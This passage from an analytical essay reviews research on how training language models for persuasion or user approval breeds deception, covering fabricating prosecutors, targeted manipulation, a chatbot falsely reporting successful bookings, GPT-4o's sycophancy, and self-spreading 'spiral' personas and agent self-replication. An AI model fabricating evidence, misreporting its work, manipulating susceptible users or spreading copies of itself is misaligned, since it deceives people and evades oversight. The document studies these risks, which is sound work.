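With a stubborn juror, who started at a 10% probability of guilt, the average shift in belief rose from 0.49 to 0.86 for the smaller model and from 0.37 to 0.86 for the larger one, out of a possible 0.9. Fabricated claims rose from about one per game to more than six. In one theft case, the trained prosecutor cited a handwritten note that was not in evidence and surveillance video from a pub, although every trial in the collection took place before 1914.

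The prosecutors also distorted real evidence more often and told the juror what to believe, for instance that the probability of guilt was now over 90%. The larger model also made more than twice as many fabricated claims after training as before in each of two games that were not part of the training. In one, a seller invites a buyer to view a house, and in the other, a nutritionist advises a patient.

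A harder audience led to more fabrication. After training, the smaller model used false information in 73% of games against a neutral juror, who started at 50%, and in nearly all games against the stubborn juror. A charity might face similar pressure once its honest appeals have won over the most easily persuaded supporters.

However, the game made lying unusually safe. The simulated juror's instructions said that the prosecutor might leave evidence out but that any evidence presented was true. A real juror would also hear from the defence and might question the video. The experiment shows what training does when the audience believes invented facts, but it gives little evidence of how often people would believe them.

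Wei and colleagues also found that honest strategies could succeed. They analysed 8,800 games for 42 persuasive strategies, 31 of which they classed as legitimate and 11 as illegitimate, and adjusted for the strength of each case and the prompt used. False information, misrepresentation and telling the juror what to believe were among the strategies most strongly associated with conviction. But logical appeals and anchoring, which uses the first piece of information as a reference point, were also associated with larger shifts. These are correlations, so they don't prove that any strategy persuaded the juror. They suggest that the prosecutors could have earned a high reward honestly, but that the reward gave them no incentive to choose honest strategies over dishonest ones.

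The models may not have recognised some of their fabrications as false, so these may not have been lies in the ordinary sense. The researchers collected invented claims from three stages of training and asked the models whether each was true. Claims from later stages were easier to recognise as false, but more heavily trained models recognised fewer of the claims in any given set. They also made more mistakes when answering as prosecutor than when asked outside the game. A test only for intentional deception would miss claims that a model doesn't recognise as false.

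### Gains and deception in three simulated markets

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, studied competition for customers, voters and readers. Two 8-billion-parameter models, one Qwen and one Llama, wrote sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for candidates and social media posts about news stories. For each item, a model wrote two texts, and 20 simulated people with different biographies chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model on the texts that most of the audience preferred. In one version, the model also learned to predict what the audience had thought of each text.

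The table gives the results of that version. The gain is how far the trained model's share of choices rose above 50% when it competed with the untrained model. The last two columns show the percentage of texts in which another model, GPT-4o, found misrepresentation (for sales) or disinformation (for elections and social media).

| Task and model | Gain, in percentage points | Misleading before training | Misleading after training |
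|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 0.5 | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 5.9 | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 3.0 | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 4.9 | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 7.5 | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 2.4 | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Deception increased in five of the six rows, even though the models were instructed to stay truthful. Some of the false details were small. An article about a bombing in Quetta, Pakistan, gave a death toll of at least 78, but a trained model wrote 80. A sales pitch described a watch case as silicone when the product description did not mention the material.

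The study's best-known figure, a 188.6% rise in disinformation on social media, is for Qwen, whose share of misleading posts nearly tripled from a low base. The study's summary also pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two numbers come from different versions of the training. The increases in deceptive marketing could easily be chance, since each test covered 1,024 products and they amount to about three or four extra misleading pitches per model.

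The results also depended on how the researchers described the audience. When they replaced the biographies with demographic profiles, the trained models still won more often. Misrepresentation in sales rose by an average of 18% relative to the untrained models, but disinformation in elections did not change on average. Disinformation on social media rose in one of the four combinations of model and training method and fell in the other three. Populist rhetoric, which El and Zou also count as misaligned, increased with both types of audience description.

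Deception can explain only a small part of the gains. The share of Qwen's social media posts that were misleading rose by about 3 percentage points. Even if each of those extra misleading posts won all of its comparisons instead of half, they would account for about 1.6 points of the 7.5-point gain. For Llama's sales pitches, the same calculation gives less than 0.2 points of the 5.9-point gain. Unless GPT-4o missed many false claims, most of the improvement came from something else, such as clearer or livelier writing.

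Real people preferred the trained model's writing in the one case the researchers checked. Shown pairs of sales descriptions written by Llama, they chose the trained model's version 520 times out of 925 (56.2%). This matches the gain with simulated customers, but the raters had no way to discover that a product was not as described. The charity's supporters could discover over time that an appeal was inaccurate, if the charity told them what their money had paid for.

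### Learning whom to mislead

A charity that sends everyone a misleading subject line can lose the goodwill of supporters who see through it. A model that writes to each supporter separately can avoid that loss. Suppose, again with invented figures, that an alarming false claim doubles donations from 2% of supporters and halves donations from the rest. Sending it to everyone would cut total donations by 47%, while sending it only to the susceptible 2% would raise them by 2%. Selecting for total donations would therefore select against the claim in a mass email but favour it in personalised messages.

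Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that training can produce this kind of targeting. They trained chatbots on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users in several settings. In one, users told a chatbot therapist about problems such as substance abuse, and the chatbot could see a description of each user's character. Susceptible users rewarded replies that encouraged the behaviour that tempted them, while other users rewarded sound advice.

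Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that group and to give everyone else appropriate advice. It did this even when the description did not say that these users were gullible. A check of average behaviour would have found little wrong. On standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy (pleasing users by agreeing with them), the model trained with 2% susceptible users scored no worse than before training.

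In another setting, deception didn't depend on users being especially gullible. A chatbot tried to book a ticket, and the booking system returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users disliked hearing about errors, so the model learned to report that the booking had succeeded. Similarly, the charity's supporters can't see what happens at the shelter.

Williams and colleagues designed the susceptible users to reward harmful replies, so the experiment doesn't show how common such people are. They argue that even a small minority of real users would be enough. They also cite a study by Wen and colleagues in which models trained on human annotators' ratings learned to mislead the annotators about factual and coding questions.

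Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked in *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* whether a minority of users could make a model dishonest in unrelated situations. They simulated about 20,000 conversations with a chatbot therapist, in which some users had biased views that led them to rate bad advice highly. They then trained a Llama model on the highest-rated conversations and tested it separately for deception.

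| Share of biased users in training | Deception rate on the separate test |
|---|---|
| No training | 26.9% |
| 0% | 27.9% |
| 10% | 30.5% |
| 20% | 28.8% |
| 50% | 33.5% |
| 100% | 36.5% |

Hu and colleagues emphasise that 10% biased users was enough to increase dishonesty. But the percentages imply a test of about 180 questions, so the rise from 27.9% to 30.5% is about four more deceptive answers, and the rate was lower with 20% biased users than with 10%. The higher rates at 50% and 100% are better evidence that biased approval can make a model less honest. In a second test, of whether the model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure, honesty also declined with 5% biased users. All users in the study were simulated.

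### User approval in ChatGPT

A similar problem occurred with real users in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

One of the changes was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's replies. The signal had looked useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that the new signal and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

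OpenAI's ordinary tests did not catch the problem. Its automated evaluations generally looked good, and in A/B tests the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because of the favourable results, despite the testers' impressions.

OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended, so the company changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. In a statement titled *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. It later promised to treat problems such as deception and sycophancy as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests look good.

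The episode is weaker evidence than an experiment because OpenAI also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and did not publish a comparison that isolates the effect of the ratings. Sycophancy is also not always deceptive, although praise that exploits a user's need for approval fits the definition of manipulation. Still, the episode shows that a model can win an A/B test with real people by behaving in a way that its developer soon judges harmful. The A/B test was part of the selection process and measured much the same thing as the new reward. The charity would make the same mistake if it trained its model on email opens and then used opens to check whether the emails had become misleading.

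### Whether audiences favour the truth

If people were much harder to persuade of false claims than true ones, selection by real audiences would by itself keep out some deception. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested this with 3,996 Americans in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with a model that argued either for or against it. Automated fact-checking rated about nine in ten of the theories false.

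The table shows how far participants' belief moved on a 100-point scale in three of the experiments, all with versions of GPT-4o.

| Model | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard version | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard version, told to use only accurate claims | +4.6 | −11.0 |

When the model was free to lie, it moved people about as far towards conspiracy theories as away from them. Participants also rated its arguments for the theories as stronger and more informative than its arguments against them. In the first experiment, 16% of participants moved at least 40 points when the model argued against a theory, compared with 7% when it argued for one. Even so, an audience like this would not reliably choose true messages over false ones.

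The instruction to be accurate reduced persuasion towards conspiracy theories by about two-thirds and made little difference to persuasion away from them. How much honesty weakens a message therefore depends on what the writer wants people to believe. A charity that actually shelters people may lose little persuasive power by sticking to the facts, while one that spends most of its donations on fundraising could lose more.

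Belief in the conspiracy theories still rose by 4.6 points with the constrained model, even though only about 6% of its claims in their favour were clearly false. A writer can mislead by choosing which true facts to mention, and a checker that examines one claim at a time won't catch this. However, a conversation correcting the false claims brought belief below its starting level, and a newer model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote conspiracy theories.

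Manipulation doesn't always make a message more effective either. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) ran experiments with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Some participants talked to Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden instruction to push them towards one side of a decision. For one group, the model was also told to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to guilt and fear. For another, it was told not to deceive. A third group read cards that favoured one side.

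On questions of public policy, telling the model to manipulate raised the share of its replies containing manipulative tactics from 8.8% to 30.3%. Both versions of the model persuaded people more than the cards did on most measures, but they did not differ significantly from each other. In the finance experiment, the manipulative version was better at strengthening views people already held, and in the health experiment it changed more people's minds. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that how often a model uses manipulative tactics does not consistently predict how well it persuades.

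Information-rich arguments compete strongly with both lies and manipulation. In Hackenburg and colleagues' political conversations, asking a model for facts made it more persuasive, but telling it to invent them did not. Deception may add little to a search that can find good factual arguments. But if false claims persuade about as well as true ones and are easier to produce, rewarding persuasion alone won't keep them out.

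### Safeguards during training

Wei and colleagues tried several ways to stop their prosecutors from using forbidden strategies. Before reinforcement learning began, listing the permitted and forbidden strategies in the prompt reduced the number of forbidden strategies per game by 6% for the smaller model and 14% for the larger one. Training first on examples in which a prosecutor had used no forbidden strategy helped more. With examples written by GPT-5.4-mini, the reductions were 45% for the smaller model and 16% for the larger one.

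These benefits faded once the models trained for belief shift alone. In some cases, a model's written reasoning listed a strategy as forbidden, and its argument then used it. The researchers therefore changed the reward as well:

reward = shift in belief − 0.3 × number of forbidden strategies used

A forbidden strategy was now worth using only if it raised the stubborn juror's belief by more than 0.3, out of a maximum possible rise of 0.9. After 200 steps with this penalty and the list of strategies in the prompt, the models used 57% and 55% fewer forbidden strategies. The shift in belief still grew, but by only 27% and 26%, compared with 76% and 132% when the models were trained for belief shift alone. Both results improved when the researchers also began with GPT-5.4-mini's clean examples. Forbidden strategies fell by 72% and 60%, and the shift in belief grew by 31% and 48%. These small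 models ended with a balance of persuasion and honesty comparable to that of GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5.

The penalty worked better against coercion than against false or distorted evidence, perhaps partly because it depended only on whether a prosecutor had used false information at all. The first fabrication in a game drew a penalty of 0.3, and later ones added nothing. A penalty for each false claim might reduce fabrication further, though the researchers did not test one.

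Teaching the models to recognise fabrications did much less. They became almost perfect at identifying invented claims, but the reward still did not favour true ones, and the models used about as many forbidden strategies as before.

The penalty can discourage only the deception that the checker detects. The same language model played the juror, imposed the penalties and measured the results, so a prosecutor could in principle have learned to deceive in ways that this model overlooked. Human reviewers agreed with 95% of the checker's verdicts on a sample of 30 games, in which half of the models had trained with the penalty. That is reassuring, although the reviewers saw the checker's verdicts before giving their own.

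The choice of forbidden strategies also matters. Wei and colleagues classify appeals to guilt and fear as legitimate, but Akbulut and colleagues classify them as manipulative. A charity that adopted Wei and colleagues' classification would not discourage its model from frightening supporters.

In the experiments by Williams and colleagues, safeguards sometimes hid the problem. Mixing in standard safety examples barely reduced harmful advice, even when they made up 75% of the training data, but it improved the model's scores on safety tests. Another safeguard used a language model to remove harmful conversations before training. This stopped the booking chatbot from falsely claiming success, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking instead, which was harder to detect.

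Companies that provide models can also refuse certain kinds of training. When El and Zou tried to train one of OpenAI's models on election material, the company's system rejected the job. They found no comparable restriction on training for sales or social media engagement.

The charity could remove misleading drafts before it compares open rates. In the earlier example with 1,000 drafts, suppose a checker removes 90% of the misleading ones and no honest ones. The chance of a misleading winner falls from 50% to 8%, and the winner's expected lead over the average honest draft falls from 3.5 percentage points to 3.3. The remaining risk comes from misleading drafts the checker misses, so someone who knows the shelter should still read the winning line before the charity sends it.

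## Text that spreads between users with nobody running the search

Text can also adapt without a charity, a mailing list or a record of open rates. Suppose a supporter posts "£9 pays for a bed tonight" on a neighbourhood forum. A stranger asks a chatbot to make it punchier and posts the result elsewhere, and other people repost whichever version they like better. The chatbot's rewriting creates variation, and reposting both selects a version and preserves it. A version's fitness is the number of copies people make, whether or not the shelter receives any money, and nobody checks the winning version before it goes out.

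### Learning outrage from likes

People adjusted their posts to their audiences long before chatbots could help. In *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*, Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues (2021) studied 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 users. They trained a program to recognise moral outrage, which they defined as anger, disgust or contempt at a perceived wrong, combined with blame or a wish to punish. They then checked whether the likes and shares a user got for outrage on one day predicted how much outrage that user expressed on the next day they tweeted.

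When feedback for outrage doubled, users expressed only 2% to 3% more outrage the next day. If the same relationship held at any scale, doubling a user's outrage would take about 28 doublings of feedback, for example from five likes per tweet to more than a billion. The effect was weaker for users who had been tweeting longer, perhaps because they had already learned what their followers liked.

Brady and colleagues also ran two experiments, with 120 people each, to test whether likes caused the change, which the tweets alone can't establish. Participants scrolled through 12 tweets from a made-up network, then chose 30 times between posting an outraged tweet and a neutral one, with an incentive to collect likes. In the first experiment, outraged tweets got more likes on average, and participants chose them more often over time. In the second, one group got more likes for neutral tweets and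 learned to choose those instead. So the same kind of learning can make posts angrier or calmer, depending on what the audience rewards.

This is guided variation without a language model, because people change their next post based on what they expect will get likes. They can also learn by copying. Participants who had first scrolled through mostly outraged tweets tended to choose outrage from the first trial, and likes changed their choices less after that.

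### Prompts that recreate a character

The best-known case involving language models began with chatbots that claimed to have "awakened". *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (Adele Lopez, 2025) calls the characters these chatbots played "spiral personas" because they wrote so often about spirals, as well as recursion and their own consciousness. Users posted the personas' manifestos on Reddit, often founded forums for them, and in many cases let them write almost all of the users' comments.

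Two kinds of text helped the personas spread. A "seed" is a short prompt meant to bring out a similar character in someone else's chatbot. A "spore" is a fuller record meant to restore one particular character, usually for its original user. Users and their chatbots wrote seeds together, tested them and posted them online. When Lopez tried a few on GPT-5, about half produced the right sort of character. Users also moved personas to other companies' models, often at the chatbot's suggestion.

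Lopez found almost no cases of this pattern before January 2025. They became much more common at the start of April, and nearly all of them began with GPT-4o. Lopez suspects that an update on 27 March caused the increase. That update came before the sycophantic one that OpenAI withdrew. Cases declined in August, when OpenAI retired GPT-4o, although OpenAI restored it within days after protests.

Lopez gathered this evidence by reading through hundreds and possibly thousands of Reddit accounts by hand. Lopez recorded 115 cases and guessed that the total was anywhere from about 2,000 people to tens of thousands. This is enough to show that people passed such prompts around, but not to measure how fast the prompts adapted. That would require successive versions of the same seed, with the number of people who tried each version and the number who passed it on. The search also missed anyone who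 never posted, and because it looked for spirals, it would mostly have found personas that talk about them.

It is also unclear how much copying took place. Some users were upset to find insights they thought were their own in other people's posts. Lopez takes this as a sign that the main themes arose independently in most cases. If so, the personas resembled one another because they came from the same model, and the seeds may have contributed little to the resemblance.

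One reader of Lopez's post objected that it said too little about what users believed. Someone who thinks a conscious being is in trouble has an ordinary reason to post its plea, just as Christians share scripture because they think it is true. This matters for selection because predicting which seeds will spread requires knowing why people pass them on. Lopez agrees that many users acted out of altruism and curiosity, but thinks the personas also flattered them into feeling important.

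### The text as the parasite

In *Persona Parasitology* (2026), Douglas asks what we could predict about these personas from the biology of parasites. He argues that the thing being copied is the pattern of information that passes between people and models, and that the persona is only a symptom. A friendly and sincere persona can therefore come from a pattern that spreads aggressively. Douglas also suggests that personas that suffer, or appear to, might spread better than others.

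Second, he separates the routes by which the pattern can spread. A biological parasite that kills its host too early can't reproduce, so its route of spread limits how much harm it can do.

| Route | What has to happen for the text to spread | Harm to users that the route allows |
|---|---|---|
| Long private relationship | The user keeps coming back for weeks or months | Low |
| Posts on public platforms | The user stays well enough to post | Higher |
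| Training data | Someone uploads the text, and a company later trains a model on it | Highest of the routes that involve users |
| Messages between AI systems | One system passes the text to another | No limit, because no user is involved |

The route also determines the generation time, which is the time from one copy to the next and corresponds to a round in the charity's scheme. Text that users post every day gets feedback much faster than text that spreads only when a company trains a new model. If each seed took one to two weeks to produce the next, only about nine to 18 generations could fit between the start of April 2025 and GPT-4o's retirement in August.

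Sydney, the unruly persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023, shows that the slow route, through training data, can work. *Sydney Telling Fables on AI and Humans* (2026) describes how to call up a version of Sydney in later models by writing only "You are Sydney" in their instructions. The training data for these models included a lot of writing about Sydney as well as Sydney's own words, so the copy may differ considerably from the original.

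### Whether separate strains appeared

Parasites tend to specialise in one route of transmission, so Douglas predicted that the personas would split into distinct strains within about a year. Some would maintain long relationships, others would burn out quickly, and strains on Reddit would differ from those on Discord. He wrote that if the personas still looked uniform in late 2026, that would be evidence against strong selection.

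There is little sign of such a split. *Philosophical vertigo with artificial intelligence* (August 2026) reports that communities interested in AI sentience have converged on similar themes and images, such as mirrors, portals and above all the spiral. This counts against Douglas's prediction and his guess that spirals would be less stable than traits that help a persona spread, such as campaigning for AI rights. But the paper cites Lopez's 2025 post for the importance of the spiral, so it isn't an independent survey of what people were posting a year later. Nobody seems to have published a later count that sorts personas by route.

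The prediction may not have had a fair test either. A commenter on *Persona Parasitology* says that new cases largely stopped appearing once GPT-4o was gone. Douglas had warned that if the phenomenon stayed small, strains would take longer to become visible because there would be few generations. He accepted that parasitology would then be a poor guide to what happens next.

He also predicted that if companies suppressed the personas, subtler ones would evolve within months. *Persona self-replication experiment* (2026) describes how OpenAI suppressed them by training its models not to support awakened personas, sending suspicious conversations to a different model and finally removing GPT-4o from ChatGPT. The seeds are still online, but the wave had ended by April 2026. This suggests that a company with full control of a model can act faster than the text adapts. The outcome might have been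 different if another developer had hosted the personas.

### Direct design or selection

A commenter on *Persona Parasitology* argues that most of Douglas's predictions fail because they assume blind evolution. Parasites change through selection because they have no better method, but a language model can improve a message directly if it can predict how the target will react. It could also write one message for Reddit and another for a private chat, so separate strains would be unnecessary.

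Douglas guesses in reply that selection among half-random changes will still drive much of the personas' development. He thinks they will develop the way much of human culture does, somewhere between blind evolution and careful design, but says he is "very unsure".

Solé, Seoane and colleagues (2026), in *Cognition spaces*, offer an equation that includes both forces. It describes how *x*ᵢ, the share of all copies that belong to variant *i*, changes over time:

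d*x*ᵢ/d*t* = *x*ᵢ(*f*ᵢ − *f̄*) + Σⱼ *M*ᵢⱼ*x*ⱼ − *x*ᵢ Σⱼ *M*ⱼᵢ

Here *f*ᵢ is how readily variant *i* spreads, and *f̄* is the average for all variants. The first term represents selection. *M*ᵢⱼ is the rate at which people and models rewrite variant *j* as variant *i*, so the other two terms add the copies that variant *i* gains through rewriting and subtract those it loses. They correspond to the transmission term in Price's equation.

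Solé and colleagues don't fit the equation to data, so the rates in this example are invented. An emotional appeal starts as 1% of all copies and competes with a plain one.

| What happens (illustrative) | Weeks until half of all copies are emotional |
|---|---|
| Emotional copies spread faster by 10% a week, with no rewriting | 46 |
| Both spread equally well, but chatbots turn plain copies into emotional ones at a rate of 5% a week | 14 |
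| Both of these | 9 |

A modest bias in rewriting can therefore change text faster than selection does. But in the second row, people don't prefer the emotional appeal, which takes over only because chatbots keep writing it. The commenter's argument requires more than such a bias, because a model can improve a message directly only if it is right about what people will pass on.

The evidence so far favours Douglas on that question. Models have been poor at predicting which of several similar messages people will respond to. A chatbot in a private conversation also sees only how one user reacts, not whether strangers repost the resulting text. Its predictions could improve if someone collected those reactions and trained a model on them, but that person would then be running the search.

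### Whether the personas evolve at all

Another commenter says that these personas don't evolve by natural selection. Companies shape a model by adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and they copy finished weights without errors, so there are no inherited differences for selection to act on. This is true of weights, but Douglas's argument is about text, which people and chatbots copy with changes.

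A related objection, which is harder to answer, is that training for user approval taught GPT-4o to produce mystical text whenever a user seemed receptive, and that the seeds and spores were mostly incidental. The commenter's main evidence is that new cases stopped when GPT-4o went away. But a parasite would also disappear if it lost its only good host, so both explanations predict this.

Testing old seeds could help to separate the two explanations, better text and GPT-4o's training. A researcher could collect seeds posted in April, June and August 2025 and try them all on the same model. If the later ones produced the persona more reliably, the text had probably improved. Otherwise, GPT-4o's training would be the more likely explanation. The test would miss any improvement in how well the seeds persuaded people to repost them, because measuring that would require human readers.

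*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with AI agents, which are language models that can use tools and act on their own. A language model first evolved messages that encouraged agents to adopt an idea and pass it on. The messages then travelled from agent to agent without further help. Many kept spreading while their original idea faded, because each agent restated it in terms that the next was more likely to accept. Longer runs gave some evidence that selection had favoured versions that spread better.

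The evolved messages also shared themes of consciousness, persistence and resonance, even when they promoted different ideas. Papadopoulos and colleagues caution that a language model wrote the changes, so its habits may have influenced the result. Those habits could also explain why so many spiral personas sounded alike without copying one another.

A brief warning made agents almost immune to the messages, and harmful ideas spread less well than harmless ones. The same evolutionary method failed when the messages had to spread through posts on a simulated social network. Papadopoulos and colleagues also looked at Moltbook, a real social network for AI agents, and found several attempts at self-spreading text but no clear success.

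### Copying a persona through training

Lopez reports that users often moved their personas to other models, but *Persona self-replication experiment* reports that pasting in a conversation usually doesn't recreate the character faithfully. Both can be true if a seed reproduces the general type of persona but not the specific character. For evolution, this means retention is poor whenever the text moves to a different model.

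The researchers tested whether further training could make better copies. The parent was a copy of GPT-4o trained on 224 conversations to make it receptive to an awakened persona from Reddit. The persona then discussed with Claude Sonnet 4.5 what a successor should preserve, such as topics to cover and habits to avoid. Claude turned the answers into specifications, and the two models generated 50 new conversations. The researchers then trained a fresh copy of GPT-4o on only these 50.

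To measure the result, they asked each model to rate seven possible identities from −2 to +2, without giving it the persona's original prompt as an instruction. The score is the rating of the awakened identity minus the average rating of the other six. It was −1.08 for ordinary GPT-4o, 0.88 for the parent and 1.38 for the copy. Training a Llama model on the same conversations raised its score only from 0.25 to 0.42.

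In a second test, the parent saw pairs of answers, one from itself and one from another model, and had to pick its own. When both models had the persona's prompt, the parent picked correctly in 29 of 50 pairs against the copy and 26 of 50 against the Llama version. Neither result differs significantly from guessing, but with 50 pairs the true rate against the copy could be between about 44% and 72%.

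Much of the resemblance still came from the prompt. When the copy had no prompt, the parent distinguished the copy's answers from its own 98% of the time. When ordinary GPT-4o had the prompt but no extra training, the parent mistook GPT-4o's answers for its own in 39 of 50 pairs. The researchers had reworded the instructions for this test after an earlier version led the parent to choose exaggerated imitations of itself.

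The experiment made one copy of one persona, and people provided the tools, money and plan. No versions competed, so it showed replication without selection. *Personality Self-Replicators* (2026) considers what would happen if AI agents could arrange their own copying. An agent whose character is stored in a few small text files could spread without anyone copying a model's weights. The post discusses Moltbunker, a project that claims to let agents run copies of themselves on computers that no one person controls. According to the post, Moltbunker is probably a cryptocurrency scam, but a working equivalent could plausibly appear within a year.

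## How much persuasion is left to gain outside the laboratory

A language model could double the speed of the charity's search and still raise little extra money. The open rate can't rise much once the charity has found nearly the best subject line. Supporters who never check their inbox don't react to any wording, and those who do may tire of whatever worked last month. How much these limits matter depends on how persuasive language models already are and how much of that persuasiveness remains outside experiments.

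### Language models against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared language models with skilled people in 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 participants. In most conversations, a participant rated a UK policy position from 0 to 100 before and after chatting with a persuader for about 14 minutes. Participants were not told whether the persuader was a person or a model. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, researched them in advance and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

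The table gives each group's effect compared with a chat about a neutral topic.

| Persuaders | Change in opinion, in points | The models' lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the debaters, after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The tournament is a rare case in which people were selected directly for how much they changed opinions. Over four rounds, 1,154 online workers held 9,475 conversations, and the most persuasive workers advanced each time. The top tenth later moved opinions 2.5 points more than random workers did, although better pay and practice may explain part of the difference.

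The coaching was closer to guided variation. Debaters saw how far each of their earlier conversations had shifted someone's opinion and what a model would have written in their place. They then made 54% more factual claims per conversation, but their gain of 1.0 point could be due to chance (95% confidence interval −0.5 to 2.5).

Earlier models had no such lead over people. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined 12 comparisons from seven studies with 17,422 participants. The models ranged from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The average difference in persuasiveness between models and people was 0.02 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.09.

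The individual results varied widely, and about 76% of the variation reflected real differences between the comparisons rather than chance. Hölbling and colleagues found that the model, topic and format together explained 82% of these real differences, and that conversations did much better than single messages. But they fitted six numbers to 12 results. Their analysis also rated GPT-3 as more persuasive than GPT-4, which suggests that it partly fitted noise. It is therefore risky to assume that a lead in long conversations about policy carries over to a subject line.

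### More information and less time to read it

The models seem to be more persuasive than the debaters mainly because they write more. A model's average reply had 294 words and began to arrive in under a second, whereas a debater took 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the models to about 55 words and 92 seconds, the models only tied with the coached debaters, and their factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasiveness. The groups also differed in other ways, so this doesn't prove that the number of claims caused those differences.

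If the extra claims did cause the gain, a search could not keep making text more persuasive by adding claims for long. Tripling the number of claims, from 12 to 37, was associated with a gain of 4.2 points. To get the same gain from another tripling, a model that now writes about 1,900 words in a conversation would have to write about 5,900, which takes some 25 minutes to read at 240 words a minute. It could put more claims into each sentence instead, but people would still have to take them in.

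A subject line has room for one claim at most, so the charity can't use this advantage there. The tie with coached champions is more relevant to short messages, and matching them at almost no cost is still useful. Models could also do better than a tie, because these models followed fixed instructions and nobody selected their messages over many rounds.

*Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) raises the possibility that models can add little because industries have already refined persuasion. The canvassers' results count against this for long text conversations, since they had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers and still lost. Short marketing text has had more testing, but Meta's system still beat the best human-written email.

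People who already agree can be persuaded only so much further. The models' lead over human persuaders was 8.7 points among people whose initial agreement was fairly low and 3.7 points among those whose initial agreement was fairly high, perhaps partly because the second group had less room to increase their agreement.

The effects also fade. Five to ten months after the policy conversations, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. In a separate experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, talking to canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased the average gift by 6.6 pence, and talking to Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3 pence. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect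 on a new donation.

### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

People in these experiments had agreed to have the conversation. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested persuasion on people who had not agreed to it. They built a chatbot with web search, voice and other features of commercial products, and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota to use it for everyday tasks. After four weeks, they randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups.

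For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had a hidden instruction to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone. It could do so at most once per conversation, in a sentence or two, and only when the subject fitted naturally. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot, and at the end one of them also had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

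| Type of persuasion | Change in opinion, in standard deviations | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of covert persuasion | 0.034 | 0.00 to 0.07 |
| One overt conversation | 0.36 | 0.31 to 0.41 |

Basic income was supposed to be an easy topic, because few people have firm views on it and it relates to jobs, money and automation. But the chatbot mentioned it in only about 3.4% of conversations. After five weeks, only a third of the group had seen a mention, so Velez and colleagues added economic news and suggested topics for all users. By the end, 40% still had not seen one. Other subjects would give a chatbot even fewer chances to raise them. In one week of September 2026, only about 0.5% of US conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting.

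The gap between the two effects is only partly explained by how rarely people saw the covert arguments. The hidden instruction raised the share of people who saw at least one argument for the intended side by 51 percentage points. If each of them had been persuaded as much as people were in the overt conversation, the average effect would have been about 0.18 standard deviations, five times the actual figure. So the covert arguments were also much less persuasive, or their effects had faded by the final survey. People whose earlier conversations gave more opportunities for these arguments received more than twice as many, but were no more persuaded.

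An earlier test on the same platform supports both explanations. When participants were paid to discuss social media, a chatbot instructed to defend it moved their opinions by 0.17 standard deviations compared with a balanced one. By the final survey, about nine weeks after the instructions were removed, the difference was 0.03 and no longer significant.

A search might find more persuasive covert arguments, but Velez and colleagues did not run one. They tuned the hidden instruction beforehand with GEPA, a prompt-rewriting system, but selected for instructions that brought up basic income often, naturally and about equally for both sides, rather than for ones that changed opinions. They also left the instruction unchanged for the full eight weeks. The experiment is therefore good evidence that one fixed, restrained instruction has little effect. It doesn't rule out a larger effect from a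 chatbot that adapts to users' reactions, is trained to persuade or draws on biased sources.

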